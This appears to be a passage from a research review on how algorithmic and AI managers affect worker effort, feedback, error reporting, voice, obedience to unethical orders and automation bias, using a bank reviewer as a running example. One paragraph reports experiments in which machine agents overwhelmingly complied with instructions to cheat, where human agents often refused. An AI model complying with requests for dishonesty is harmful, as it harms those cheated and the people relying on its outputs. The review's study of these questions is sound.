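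Dismissals may produce a similar pattern. Strobel describes a laboratory experiment by Corgnet (2023) in which either a human or an algorithm decided which of two workers to dismiss. The algorithm always dismissed the less productive one, while human managers could consider other things, such as a worker's handicap. Dismissed workers reacted more negatively to a human's decision than to an algorithm's, though this depended on the task. Workers who kept their jobs generally performed better if a human had chosen them, but the difference was not significant for most tasks. The human managers had more discretion than the algorithm, so workers may have been reacting to that discretion and not only to the manager being human. An algorithm that also weighed workers' circumstances might anger them more than one that compared only their productivity.

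Margalit and Raviv designed an experiment to test directly how workers react to good and bad treatment, with mistakes as the main outcome. In *The Effect of Algorithmic Management on Work Performance* (2023), a preregistration filed before they collected any data, they planned to tell workers that either a member of the HR team or an algorithm had assigned their task. Some workers would get a better-paid, higher-status task that they wanted, and others a worse one that they did not. All would then rate the tone of eight comments about the future of fashion. Two comments were neutral and one had the opposite tone to the rest, so a worker could make up to three errors by misjudging them.

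Spotting a comment that doesn't fit is closer to a reviewer's job than writing a slogan, but three of the eight comments here didn't fit, whereas the bank's reviewer is looking for perhaps one bad draft in a hundred. Margalit and Raviv predicted that people would put in less effort for an algorithm than for a human after both good and bad assignments. Abel and colleagues report that Margalit and Raviv's finished paper found positive feedback from AI managers less motivating than positive feedback from human managers. Abel and colleagues did not find this disadvantage for AI praise among their own volunteers. The two experiments differ in what the feedback was about and in whether the AI assigned the work or judged it, so either result could be specific to its setting.

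### Comparing the designs

| Experiment | Task | Pay at stake | Length | What the software did | Result under AI or automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abel and colleagues | Fundraising message | Nothing, or up to $11 | About 10 minutes, with a follow-up a week later | A language model rated messages | 12–14% less writing time among the less committed |
| Almog and colleagues | 20 photo captions | Up to $20 | 75 minutes | ChatGPT graded captions | Longer and faster, but worse for their length |
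| Strobel | Choosing an effort level | $1.20 bonus | About 10 minutes | Nothing; a manager fixed the threshold early | 8–13 points less effort out of 120 |
| Dong and colleagues, personality test | 100 questions | $1.30 bonus | About 15 minutes, with a verdict the next day | A script applied fixed rules | No detectable difference |
| Dong and colleagues, Minecraft | Making a pickaxe | Up to $1.50 | 40 minutes | Trained programs rated workers and set pay | Motivation held up under one AI and fell under another |

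The experiments in which real AI evaluators reduced effort used tasks where quality is a matter of taste. People may see less reason to object when software only has to count something. In Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's slider task, control by an algorithm did not reduce output, though control by a human increased it. In an Alibaba warehouse, according to UCLA Anderson Review, workers who thought an algorithm had set their workload were about 16 percent more productive than those who thought a manager had. The personality test does not fit this explanation well, because the algorithm did no worse there even though people tend to think that judging someone's seriousness takes psychological insight.

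Higher stakes do not seem to protect against the effect. The caption writers had the most to gain and still changed how they worked, and performance pay did not reduce the loss among the fundraising volunteers. But all these sums were small compared with a salary, and nobody risked losing a job.

Whether the AI was real may matter less than it seems. The fundraising volunteers and caption writers finished their work before they saw any rating, so they were responding to the announcement that an AI would judge them. How seriously people took the personality test was also a response to the announcement, since they learned the verdict only the next day. Researchers measured motivation or effort after people had heard from their evaluator only in the Minecraft and slogan experiments. As a group, the experiments therefore provide little evidence about what happens after people work under the same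 software for months.

Sample size may also explain some of the disagreement. Among all paid fundraising volunteers, AI evaluation reduced writing time by about 0.14 standard deviations. The personality test experiment had 504 workers, and an experiment of that size would detect such an effect only about a third of the time. The true difference in that experiment could be as large as eight percentage points in either direction. Both results are compatible with a modest average loss of effort, concentrated among people who don't care much about the work.

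### Muted reciprocity, doubt, or guesses about the standard

If reciprocity is muted, people should respond less strongly to good and bad treatment. The Minecraft fairness ratings and the dismissals in Corgnet's study both fit this. But the Minecraft ratings reflect what people said rather than what they did, and the fundraising volunteers' slogans are evidence against muted reciprocity. It also can't easily explain why the less committed volunteers wrote less, since their evaluator had not yet treated them well or badly. They may have held the decision to use AI against the charity, as some potential donors said they would.

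Doubt about the evaluator is a better explanation for the results with the fundraising messages, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the loss there and does not easily explain the results for the committed volunteers and the technology enthusiasts. It explains little in Strobel's experiment, where a human set the threshold in both processes and workers trusted the two about equally.

A simpler possibility is that people adjust to what they think the evaluator will reward. Strobel's workers expected a lower threshold and gave less. The caption writers may have thought that ChatGPT would reward length and be less sensitive to quality, although Almog and colleagues' results do not establish that this was the writers' reason. The result for the "human-like" AI is a problem for this account too, because the volunteers changed their minds about what it would reward but did not spend more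 time on the message.

Most of these participants had to guess how the software would judge their work. After a year of scores, the bank's reviewer knows that it measures speed and agreement with reference answers. An effect that depends on mistaken guesses should fade with that experience, but the reviewer will also have learned that looking up a fee does not raise the score.

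## AI supervision inside companies

Experiments inside companies can show whether people still put in less effort under an AI manager in real jobs over weeks or months. In several, output rose under AI supervision, but this was output that companies can easily count, such as money collected or items picked, not errors caught.

### Better feedback from a less trusted source

*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) studied 265 recently hired employees at a large financial company in Asia, whose job was to phone people with overdue loans. For a month, each employee made 100 calls a day and received a daily email that pointed out mistakes in a sample of five calls and suggested better wording. Either an AI system or one of six experienced managers wrote the feedback. The company also decided at random whether the email would name the AI or a manager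 as its author, so about half of the employees were misinformed about who was assessing them.

| Who wrote the feedback | Author named in the email | Collected per day (local currency) | Change from the month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Manager | 11,882 | +24.2% |
| AI | AI | 11,212 | +19.3% |
| Manager | Manager | 10,489 | +9.5% |
| Manager | AI | 9,994 | +4.0% |

Employees whose feedback actually came from the AI collected 12.9 percent more than those whose feedback came from managers. Employees who believed the AI had written their feedback collected 5.4 percent less than those who believed a manager had. A company that openly replaces managers' feedback with an AI's gets both effects. Among employees whose emails truthfully stated who had written their feedback, the AI group collected 6.9 percent more than the manager group, or 8.6 percent more after adjusting for the AI group's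 slightly weaker month beforehand. This net gain is the relevant figure for employers who have to tell workers about such a system, as Article 26 of the AI Act will require for high-risk uses.

The AI found about 24 mistakes per email, compared with 11 for the managers, and offered more suggestions for fixing each one. Among employees who received the AI's feedback, those who knew its source had stopped making 14 of their first-week mistakes by the fourth week, while those who thought it came from a manager had stopped making 18. So part of the loss from telling employees that the feedback came from AI seems to come from people ignoring good advice rather than slacking.

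In a survey afterwards, employees who thought the AI had assessed them trusted the feedback less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI. An online experiment can hardly reproduce this worry as a reason for lower performance, because its caption writers don't have jobs at stake. Trust depended much more on what the emails said than on whether they named the AI. It was 4.7 points higher when the AI had actually written the feedback and only 0.8 points lower when the email named the AI. This fits Qin and colleagues' finding that employees considered AI evaluations more accurate than the average manager's.

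Naming the AI led to a loss of around 800 a day among employees with up to three months at the company, but Tong and colleagues found no statistically significant loss among those who had been there for four months or more. They suggest that established employees feel safer because they have contacts in the company. But nobody in the experiment had worked there for more than about seven months, and each of the four tenure groups was small. Turnover in call centres is high, so people who last six months may differ from newcomers in other ways.

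The experiment probably understates how valuable a human manager's feedback can be. The emails named no particular manager, and these managers had no say over promotions or dismissals, so employees had little relationship with them to lose. The experiment also predates today's language models. Its system compared transcripts with a bank of good examples, whereas a newer one could comment on calls that fit no example. Employees today might trust such feedback more, or they might worry more about losing their jobs.

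This kind of feedback could also help the bank's reviewer. If the reviewer approved a test draft with a wrong fee, the software could flag the mistake the next morning, which the reviewer might find more useful than a score. But the software can only train reviewers to catch errors it already recognises, and the bank needs human reviewers mostly to catch the errors the software misses.

### Who hands out the work

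The largest gain comes from a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports on workers there who fetched ordered goods from the shelves. For 15 days, half of them scanned a barcode to get each list of goods, and the other half got their lists from a person. The same rule assigned the lists in both groups, so the software's only advantage was how it appeared to workers.

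Workers who thought an algorithm had assigned their lists picked 17.9 percent faster, or 15.6 percent after adjustment for demographics, time of day and workload. They also rated the process about one standard deviation fairer. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, the gains were largest among workers who cared most about fairness. The workers earned an hourly wage, so they presumably made no extra money by picking faster.

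That difference in fairness is about nine times as large as the one Newman and colleagues found among university employees, and it goes in the opposite direction. The kind of decision probably explains the contrast. Workers who suspect a supervisor of giving friends the easy lists can gain from having a machine assign them, and assigning a list of twenty items doesn't require judging anyone's leadership potential.

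A gain of 15.6 percent is surprisingly large next to DellaVigna and colleagues' envelope experiment, in which extra motivation raised output only slightly. Walking around a warehouse may leave more room to speed up than working with envelopes. The estimate could also be too high because the experiment had only 50 workers, although Bai and colleagues got similar results with a second group. Before the experiment, workers took printed lists from a pile on a table, so some of the gap may come from people slowing down when a person seemed to start choosing their workload, rather than from enthusiasm for the algorithm.

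### Software that decides and software that suggests

An experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency comes closer to a reviewer's work. The agency's legal analysts read inspection reports, establish which violations a company has committed and propose fines. Ferreira and Cermeño León's *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (2026) followed 95 analysts and 1,405 cases in the second half of 2023. An algorithm chose the cases for 56 of the analysts, and managers chose them for the other 39.

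Analysts finished 38 percent of cases on time under the algorithm and 44 percent under the managers. After adjustment for analyst and case characteristics, the gap was about 5 percentage points, significant only at the 10 percent level. Almost all of the shortfall was in complex cases. Managers tended to give these to experienced analysts, while the algorithm, which balanced workloads, largely did not, so lost motivation is probably not the main reason for the shortfall. The managers may also have matched people to cases unusually well, because the experiment left them with fewer analysts to consider.

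A bank could have the same problem even if no one is offended. If its software divides drafts evenly among reviewers, a complaint about an obscure fee may go to a reviewer who has never seen the fee schedule.

Ferreira and Cermeño León planned to count the corrections each analysis needed, a fairly direct measure of mistakes, but could not. They found no detectable difference in fines, appeals, or the number of violations identified per case, which averaged 3.4. The violation count is the closest any of these experiments comes to counting caught errors, but the estimate is compatible with anything from 19 percent fewer violations under the algorithm to 11 percent more, and nobody knows how many violations the analysts missed.

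The same software suggested completion dates for some cases. When managers had assigned the work, analysts were about 5 percentage points more likely to finish a case on time if it came with a date. When the algorithm had assigned it, the dates made almost no difference. This difference between the two groups is not statistically significant, but it suggests that software may be more useful as an adviser than as a replacement for the manager.

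Food delivery riders also did better in some respects when software only advised them. In *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker*, Chan, Kyung and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with members of a large riders' union in Asia. An algorithm assigned orders to some riders, others chose from a list it recommended, and a third group worked without it. In a summary of the study, Kyung reports that riders who chose from the list took longer to deliver than those assigned orders, but made more profit for the distance they travelled. They also felt more competent and autonomous than either other group. Union members may be warier of algorithmic control than other riders, who may therefore benefit less from having a choice.

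A platform that looked only at delivery times would have judged the recommended list a failure. The bank would make a similar mistake if it let reviewers choose which drafts to look at again and then judged the change by the number of drafts cleared.

### Which workers improve, and at what

*The Implications of Artificial Intelligence Feedback for Worker Productivity* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) reports a large randomized experiment in which an AI supervisor made the lowest-ranked sales workers more productive and the highest-ranked less productive. The highest-ranked workers became less productive largely because they dealt with customers less efficiently.

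The American Marketing Association's *Coaching Sales Agents Use AI and Human Coaches Jointly* (2020) describes a series of experiments at two financial technology companies that compared AI coaches with human managers. The pattern there was different, with middle-ranked agents gaining most from the AI, according to Fox School of Business' *The impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI) coaches on sales agents*. Neither pattern applies easily to oversight, because the bank's software might well rank its most careful reviewer near the bottom and then coach that person to work faster.

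A financial services company gradually introduced an AI tool that assessed its call centre agents and guided their training. Janssen's *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* used the gradual introduction to estimate the tool's effect. Agents spent 10 percent less time on each call, and customers were, if anything, slightly more satisfied. Newer agents saved the most time, because they put clients on hold for less of the call. In the debt collection experiment, newer workers lost the most from knowing about the AI, but given their gains in the call centre, it may be a mistake to keep AI feedback from them.

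In *Algorithmic Supervisor and Employee Performance*, Gu, Li and Zhang examined 220,085 calls at another company from the three months before and after it began moving from human supervisors to an algorithmic one in September 2019. Customers became more satisfied, but agents served fewer of them. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment, since the season or the mix of customers may also have changed. Still, the result counts against the idea that supervision by software always pushes people to work faster.

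Customer satisfaction is also an imperfect guide to accuracy, because a customer who is politely quoted an outdated fee can still be happy with the call. Agents who put clients on hold less often may have either learned the answers or stopped looking them up.

### Avoiding bad numbers

An AI manager has to record what people do, and the recording alone may change how they work. At a large American gas utility, sensors in trucks, computers and handheld devices tracked how mechanics spent their time, but only supervisors could see the results. *The Performance Effects of Giving Front-Line Employees Direct Access to Performance Data* (Bernstein and Li, 2026) compared four work centres where mechanics gained access to their own and their teammates' figures with seven where they did not.

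Mechanics who could see the figures cut their "nonproductive" time by 11 percent relative to the others. Their productive time, meaning time spent on work that earned revenue, hardly changed, and they spent much of the time they saved on whatever other activity was most convenient. They talked more about not wanting to stand out for wasting time than about doing more productive work. One said that the data led people to "conform, not excel".

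The improvement was greater among mechanics who felt poorly supported by their supervisors, which agrees with the simple model of kindness and effort. It was also greater among those who cared more about external rewards than about the work itself. However, no software evaluated these mechanics, and their supervisors still gave them feedback.

Research on electronic monitoring in general is less encouraging. Meta-analyses by Siegel and colleagues (2022) and Ravid and colleagues (2023) found no consistent gain in performance, but more stress. Even with an average effect near zero, monitoring could improve performance in some workplaces and reduce it in others, as happened with the high- and low-ranked sales workers. Much of this monitoring also involves no AI, and an ordinary supervisor may read the data.

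A reviewer who wants above all not to stand out will clear the 240 drafts and leave the fee schedule alone.

### Managers who correct the record

In Amazon's warehouses, software tracks work closely, but human managers still decide what many of the numbers mean. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on two years of research in workers' online communities and interviews with 16 workers from 16 warehouses. Scanners time the workers from one item to the next. If a scanner registers nothing for a few minutes, the system logs "time off task". A manager may then ask the worker for an explanation, and a good one can clear the record.

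The system makes mistakes that workers could not fix alone. It once logged a worker as on break for an hour when she had been working. She avoided trouble because she got on well with her managers, and she thought others might not be so lucky. The scanners also don't record some work, such as restocking stations or training new colleagues, so a worker or a manager has to enter it by hand.

The bank's reviewer has no team leader who could hear about the fee schedule and record those six minutes as work. But workers on bad terms with a manager may find it harder to clear their records, and managers can also abuse the power to edit them. One worker said managers hid hours in the system to make their own figures look better.

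A human manager who works mainly from these numbers may not treat workers much more warmly than software does. One worker who helped run a picking team said that on busy days she sometimes left a person picking for ten hours and forgot even to say hello. So an employer that keeps its human managers but has them spend the day on a dashboard may still lose some of the goodwill they used to create.

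Workers also found ways to meet the scanning system's requirements without working as the company intended. If the system sent them on a slow route, some logged out for five minutes so that it would reassign the route. Others printed barcodes and scanned them in one place instead of walking to each shelf. These accounts can't show how common the tricks are, because Cheon and Erickson found their interviewees through online communities and interviewed no managers.

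In one of the tricks, a worker with ten copies of a book to shelve scanned a single copy ten times and then put all ten away together. This makes the worker look faster, and it does no harm if the count is right and the books are all the same. But it removes a check that would catch a miscount or a wrong title. A reviewer could do much the same with ten similar drafts by reading the first and approving the rest. The software would record ten quick decisions, and an outdated fee in the seventh draft would go out to the customer.

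## Reporting errors, helping colleagues and refusing bad instructions

If a reviewer approves a draft without reading it and a wrong fee goes out, the bank may eventually trace the mistake. It will almost never find out about a reviewer who noticed the outdated fee, corrected one draft and told nobody. Yet telling the maintenance team is far more useful than correcting one draft, because it can stop every later draft from repeating the mistake.

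Researchers use the term "voice" for messages like this, in which someone speaks up at work about errors, risks or improvements without being required to. Voice takes effort and, unlike ordinary hard work, carries a personal risk. The reviewer may annoy whoever chose the AI system, or have to admit to approving the same mistake last week, while customers and colleagues get most of the benefit. A manager can see that a shift was slow but not that someone decided against writing a message, so changes in output under an AI manager are weak evidence about reporting.

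### Why well-run hospital units reported more errors

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, tested whether better-run hospital units make fewer drug errors. Across eight units, detected error rates were higher where staff thought more highly of their nurse manager and their unit, the opposite of what she expected. The best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst, according to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*.

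A second researcher, who did not know these results, then interviewed the staff and watched them work. In the two units with the most reported errors, nurses said that documenting mistakes was normal and that they were never afraid to tell the nurse manager. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse from a harsher unit who, after a mistake, "was made to feel like a two-year-old". Edmondson concluded that a detected error rate depends on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Where errors have serious consequences, she thought willingness may matter more.

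The open units had what she calls psychological safety, the belief that one can admit a mistake or raise a concern without suffering for it. Eight units are too few to rule out other explanations, and the managers were not assigned at random. But the ambiguity she noticed affects any organisation that counts reports. Suppose the bank's AI system has 100 faults a year and reviewers report 40 of them. After an AI manager takes over, reports fall to 30. From that count alone, the bank can't tell whether the system now has only 75 faults and reviewers are as willing to report as before, or it still has 100 and reviewers are less willing.

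Edmondson also found that psychological safety varied between units of the same hospital, depending largely on particular doctors and nurse managers. A bank that puts the same AI manager over every team would probably reduce such differences. Teams that had a frightening leader might then report more errors, and teams that had an approachable one might report fewer, much as in the simple model of kindness and effort.

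### How strongly leadership goes with voice

Frazier and colleagues later combined 136 samples in a meta-analysis of psychological safety. Psychological safety had a correlation of .31 with voice, based on eight samples and 4,758 people. People also felt safer when they had a good relationship with their leader, with a correlation of .45 when the same person rated both and .29 when the ratings came from different people. If a good relationship with a leader encouraged voice only by making people feel safe, its correlation with voice would be about .29 × .31, or .09.

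Direct estimates are much higher. *Could transformational leadership predict employee voice behaviour*, another meta-analysis, puts the relationship between voice and an inspiring style of leadership at .48. The relationship was stronger in self-reported data, so part of it may come from contented employees describing both their manager and themselves generously. The true figure is probably between the two, which would fit the correlations of roughly .2 to .3 between fair treatment and helpful behaviour in the justice meta-analyses.

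Feeling safe may do more to prevent silence than to encourage suggestions. The meta-analysis *When is silence golden* found that psychological safety accounted for much of the explained variation in silence, while factors such as autonomy accounted for much of the explained variation in speaking up. An AI manager that nobody fears but that dictates every step could therefore reduce fear as an obstacle to reporting while adding a lack of autonomy as a new one.

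The reviewer's message is also a warning, and warnings are less welcome than suggestions. Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine, in *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms*, found that people who suggested more improvements tended to perform better at their jobs, while people who gave more warnings about harmful practices tended to perform worse. Managers may give lower ratings to people who bring bad news, or warnings may take time away from other work. People in badly run teams also have more to warn about. Whatever the reason, a bank that trained its software on old performance ratings could end up with an AI manager that gives low scores to people who raise alarms.

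### Less advice for colleagues

All of this concerns human managers. The best evidence on optional help under an AI manager is *Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation*, by Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues, which reports five preregistered studies with 3,153 people. The researchers summarize the main results in *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024), for the Technical University of Munich.

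In a survey of transport, distribution and logistics workers, those under algorithmic management were less inclined to help colleagues, even after adjustment for organisation size, job satisfaction, income and other differences. Workers in algorithmically managed jobs may still differ from others in ways the survey did not measure, so Granulo and colleagues also ran an experiment.

Researchers paid about 1,000 gig workers to write advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. They randomly assigned either an algorithm or a person to guide and evaluate each worker. Afterwards, they asked the workers for advice to help others write good slogans. Workers under the algorithm gave roughly 20 percent less advice, and their advice was worse. The quality of the slogans did not differ significantly between the two groups.

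The loss of advice is close in size to the loss that Abel and colleagues found in the optional hashtag task among less committed, unpaid volunteers. Writing advice for strangers is similar to writing to the maintenance team in that it helps other people and does not improve the writer's own score. But the researchers asked for the advice, and giving it was safe, so the loss could be larger or smaller for reports of faults that nobody asked about.

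In the slogan experiment, the algorithm both guided and evaluated people, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. In another experiment, Granulo and colleagues had people read about a manager who either evaluated workers or planned their schedules, alone or with an algorithm's help. Using an algorithm reduced people's motivation to help others only when the task was evaluation. Participants were imagining a workplace, so this is weaker evidence than the missing advice, but it fits the fairness ratings from 2016, in which people objected far more to an algorithm that evaluated workers than to one that scheduled shifts.

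The manager in this scenario was always a human who used the algorithm. If the result holds in real workplaces, a bank can't avoid the problem by having a team leader look over the software's scores. Having software assign the drafts and a person judge the work looks safer. Regular contact between colleagues may also help, because in the survey, algorithmic management was less strongly linked to unhelpfulness where workers often interacted. Granulo and colleagues suggest shared break rooms and team rotations for this reason, but tested neither. Reviewers who work alone at home would have little of this protection.

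### Speaking up to software

Some people might find software easier to talk to than a boss, because it has no pride to hurt and is unlikely to hold a grudge. In *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders*, Wang, Sun and colleagues tested this idea in three scenario experiments in China. Participants imagined working under either a human leader or an AI system with power over their tasks, appraisals and pay. The leader asked for opinions, and participants could see a problem with its plan.

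In the first experiment, participants rated their willingness to speak up on a scale from 1 to 9, averaging 7.1 with the AI and 6.7 with the human. In the largest experiment, which had 453 participants, the ratings were 7.3 and 7.0. Both gaps are about 0.3 standard deviations. In the remaining experiment, participants preferred to raise a badly divided workload with the AI, but showed no significant preference for conflict between colleagues. Participants also felt safer with the AI, and this statistically accounted for most of their greater willingness to speak up.

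Participants reported only what they intended to do, and it is easier to say one would speak up than to do it. The AI in the scenarios also had two advantages that the bank's software lacks, because it asked for suggestions and could discuss them. In addition, participants were criticising the leader's own plan, which might offend a human leader. A team leader who did not help build the drafting system has less reason to mind hearing about an outdated fee.

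*Will Employees Still Speak up Under Algorithmic Management* (2026) studied 351 people working at Meituan, a Chinese delivery platform, including delivery workers and station staff. They first reported how much the company's software directed their methods, scheduled their work, monitored them and gave them feedback. Two weeks later, they rated how responsible they felt for improving things at work. After another two weeks, their supervisors rated how much they spoke up.

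| What workers said the software did | Correlation with feeling responsible for improvements |
|---|---|
| Directed how they worked | −.68 |
| Scheduled their work | −.61 |
| Monitored them | −.56 |
| Gave them feedback | +.37 |

Workers who felt more responsible also spoke up more, with a correlation of .44. The results for monitoring and feedback contrasted even though the survey questions were similar. One question was whether the system collected data to evaluate the worker's performance, and the other was whether it gave the worker evaluations or feedback based on results. Evaluation may discourage people mainly when they learn nothing from it. If so, software that showed reviewers which errors they had missed could affect them differently from software that only scored them.

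The study has serious weaknesses, though. All the participants worked for the same heavily automated company, so the study compares workers' impressions of the software rather than AI managers with human ones. People who like to improve things may also feel less controlled by the same system. Station managers handed out and collected the paper questionnaires, which could have made workers cautious despite the promise of confidentiality. Nearly 9 percent of the participants reported having a doctorate, which is surprising for workers at delivery stations. The supervisors could rate only what they had heard or noticed.

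The two lines of research also have different findings on scheduling, which was associated with less responsibility at Meituan but had no effect on helpfulness in Granulo and colleagues' scenarios. The Meituan questions covered whether software decided when people could take a break, which is more intrusive than planning a rota.

Theorists also disagree. *Tensions in algorithmic HRM* argues that workers' silence on app-based platforms has to do with opaque systems and the removal of human intermediaries. *Voice in the algorithmic era* predicts that gig workers will speak up more under algorithmic control, because clear guidance and prompt feedback make them more engaged. Both could be right about different workers. Clear guidance might help workers put a problem into words, but they still need a way to report it.

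### Instructions that reviewers should refuse

Oversight sometimes depends on people refusing bad instructions. If the bank falls behind, a manager might tell reviewers to approve every draft about fees without reading it. *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,701 people, who were less likely to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. The result held up in a preregistered experiment with real incentives. Lanz and colleagues attribute it partly to people seeing an AI supervisor as having less of a mind.

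This seems good for oversight, but people also seem less willing to follow good advice when it comes from an AI supervisor. *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) reports six scenario experiments with 1,642 people. In one, participants said how many hours a year they would volunteer for an environmental project. A human or AI supervisor then recommended 416 hours, and participants could change their answer. On average, they moved 67 percent of the way towards the human's recommendation and 34 percent towards the AI's. At those rates, someone who had planned 100 hours would go up to about 312 for the human and 207 for the AI.

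That difference was only just statistically significant, and it fell slightly short of significance after adjustment for age, gender and knowledge of AI. In another experiment, 172 students planned how far to walk for charity, and they moved 64 percent of the way for a human supervisor and 45 percent for an AI supervisor. Xu and colleagues found that participants worried less about what an AI supervisor would think of them, which partly explained the gap.

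An AI manager may therefore have less moral influence in general. Reviewers might resist its order to approve drafts unread, but they might also be less likely to listen when it urges them to check a draft again. But both charity experiments used voluntary recommendations, and reviewers may respond differently to an instruction that affects their pay. Caring less about a manager's opinion could also explain why Wang and colleagues' participants felt freer to criticise an AI leader.

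Whether a bad instruction reaches reviewers depends partly on whether a person or a machine passes it down. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* describes experiments in which people gave instructions to human and machine agents. When told to cheat as much as possible, the machines overwhelmingly complied, while the humans were much more likely to refuse, even though they earned more by complying. A human team leader might also refuse to pass on an order to approve drafts without reading them.

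Suppose senior staff issue ten such orders. If human team leaders relay five and reviewers follow 80 percent of those, reviewers carry out four. If an AI manager relays all ten and reviewers follow 60 percent, they carry out six. These numbers are invented, but they show how the bank's oversight could get worse even as reviewers became less obedient. Newer models may refuse more such requests than the models in the experiments did.

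People may still be willing to report misconduct that involves AI. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026) had people tell a human or AI agent how much to favour profit over accuracy when reporting die rolls. Inaccurate reports could cost a charity money. Another 300 participants could pay to flag an instruction, which cancelled the gain and gave the money to the charity. They flagged more often when the instruction was more unethical, and the type of agent itself made no difference. People gave AI agents more unethical instructions, so participants flagged those more often, which fully offset the extra harm from delegating to AI.

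This evidence is more convincing than a survey because it measures behaviour that had a real cost. But Purcell and colleagues varied who received the instruction, not who managed the observers. The observers also saw the unethical instruction and knew that flagging it would work. The bank's reviewer has to notice the wrong fee before reporting it, and may never hear whether anyone fixed it.

### The missing experiment

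None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, tested whether having an AI manager changes how many AI errors reviewers catch. The behaviour measured under AI managers is mainly advice about slogans and responses to unethical instructions.

A suitable experiment would hire reviewers for about four weeks, long enough for them to learn what their scores don't measure. It would randomly assign them to a human manager, a human deputy or an AI manager. The human manager would have delegated the job to the deputy and the AI manager, and the deputy would serve the same purpose as the human delegate in the lending game. All three groups would need the same quota, pay and quality of feedback. To keep the feedback equal without deceiving anyone, the human manager could write the scoring rules and feedback messages in advance, and whoever supervised each group would apply them after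 each shift. Any AI-generated grades shown beside the drafts should also be identical across groups.

The researchers would then plant problems in the work and intercept the affected drafts before they reached customers.

| What the researchers plant | What they measure |
|---|---|
| A serious error in a single draft | Whether the reviewer stops it |
| An outdated fee that appears in many drafts | Whether the reviewer tells the maintenance team |
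| A question from a new colleague | How much help the reviewer gives |
| An instruction to approve a batch unread | Whether the reviewer reads it anyway |
| An instruction to check a batch twice | Whether the reviewer does so |

The last two would show whether reviewers resist only bad instructions or are less likely to follow any instruction from software. Planting the faults would also remove the ambiguity in Edmondson's data, because the researchers would know how many there were to report. The drafts that count towards a reviewer's score should contain none of the single errors, since the experiment is about care that the manager can't see.

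Such an experiment is feasible but would need many reviewers. With two planted errors per shift, each reviewer would see 40 in twenty shifts. Detecting a drop in the catch rate from an assumed 80 percent to 75 percent by the usual statistical standards would take about 1,090 errors per group if every error were independent. But some reviewers are more careful than others, so 40 errors seen by one person provide less information than 40 seen by different people. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between errors seen by the same reviewer, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, to about 5,350. The experiment would then need 134 reviewers in each group, or about 400 altogether.

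Reporting is harder to study because each fault gives a reviewer only one chance to report it. Suppose 30 percent of reviewers would normally report the outdated fee. Detecting a fall to 24 percent, the same proportional drop that Granulo and colleagues found in advice, would take about 860 reviewers per group. With 134 per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a fall to about 16 percent or lower. Planting a different fault each week would give reviewers more chances to report, but those who get no useful reply to their first report may not make a second. The researchers would therefore have to decide in advance who answers the reports, and plan the replies as carefully as the scores.

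## Reviewers who rely on AI, and what keeps them checking

Reviewers also use AI. The bank's reviewer sees a second AI system's grade beside every draft, and may stop checking the drafts closely because the grade is usually right. Either a human or an AI manager could overlook this, because a reviewer who relies on the grades may seem as busy as before.

This is automation bias, and it can arise without resentment or muted reciprocity, even in a reviewer who likes the job and the employer.

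### Errors of omission and commission

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, separates two kinds of mistake. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. They make an error of commission when they follow the aid's advice without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. A reviewer who approves a draft with last year's fee because the grader passed it makes an error of omission. A reviewer who changes a correct fee because the grader flagged it makes an error of commission.

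Skitka had 80 students do a simulated flight task, in which they tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events needing a response, but it failed to announce six events out of 100. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.9 of them on average, although they knew that the gauges, unlike the aid, were always right.

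Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. An employer that looked only at the average would be pleased with the aid, even if the few events it missed were the serious ones.

The students underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. But those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility made more errors, with a correlation of .66 for errors of commission. The students answered these questions after the task, so some may have been explaining their mistakes.

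### Why better AI can weaken checking

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models why people check less as AI improves. A recruiter must decide whether a candidate is good, and an AI gives the candidate a score s between 0 and 1. Good candidates' scores follow the density a·s^(a−1) and poor candidates' scores follow a·(1−s)^(a−1), where a measures the AI's precision. At a = 1 the score is pure noise, and as a increases, good candidates score closer to 1 and poor ones closer to 0.

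If a share p of all candidates are good, the probability that a candidate with score s is good is

s^(a−1)·p / [s^(a−1)·p + (1−s)^(a−1)·(1−p)]

The recruiter can accept the AI's verdict or check further, which always reveals the right answer but reduces the recruiter's payoff by C. A correct decision adds 1 to that payoff, so checking is worthwhile only when the probability lies between C and 1 − C.

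Suppose half of the candidates are good, C is 0.1, and a candidate scores 0.8. With a = 2, the AI alone would be right 75 percent of the time, and this candidate has a 0.80 probability of being good, so the recruiter checks. With a = 3, the AI alone would be right 87.5 percent of the time and the probability rises to 0.94, so the recruiter accepts all such candidates unchecked, including the roughly 6 percent who are poor.

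The table applies the same assumptions to AI systems of different quality.

| AI's accuracy on its own | Decisions the recruiter checks | Wrong decisions that remain | AI's mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% | 96% |
| 85% | 49% | 1.6% | 89% |
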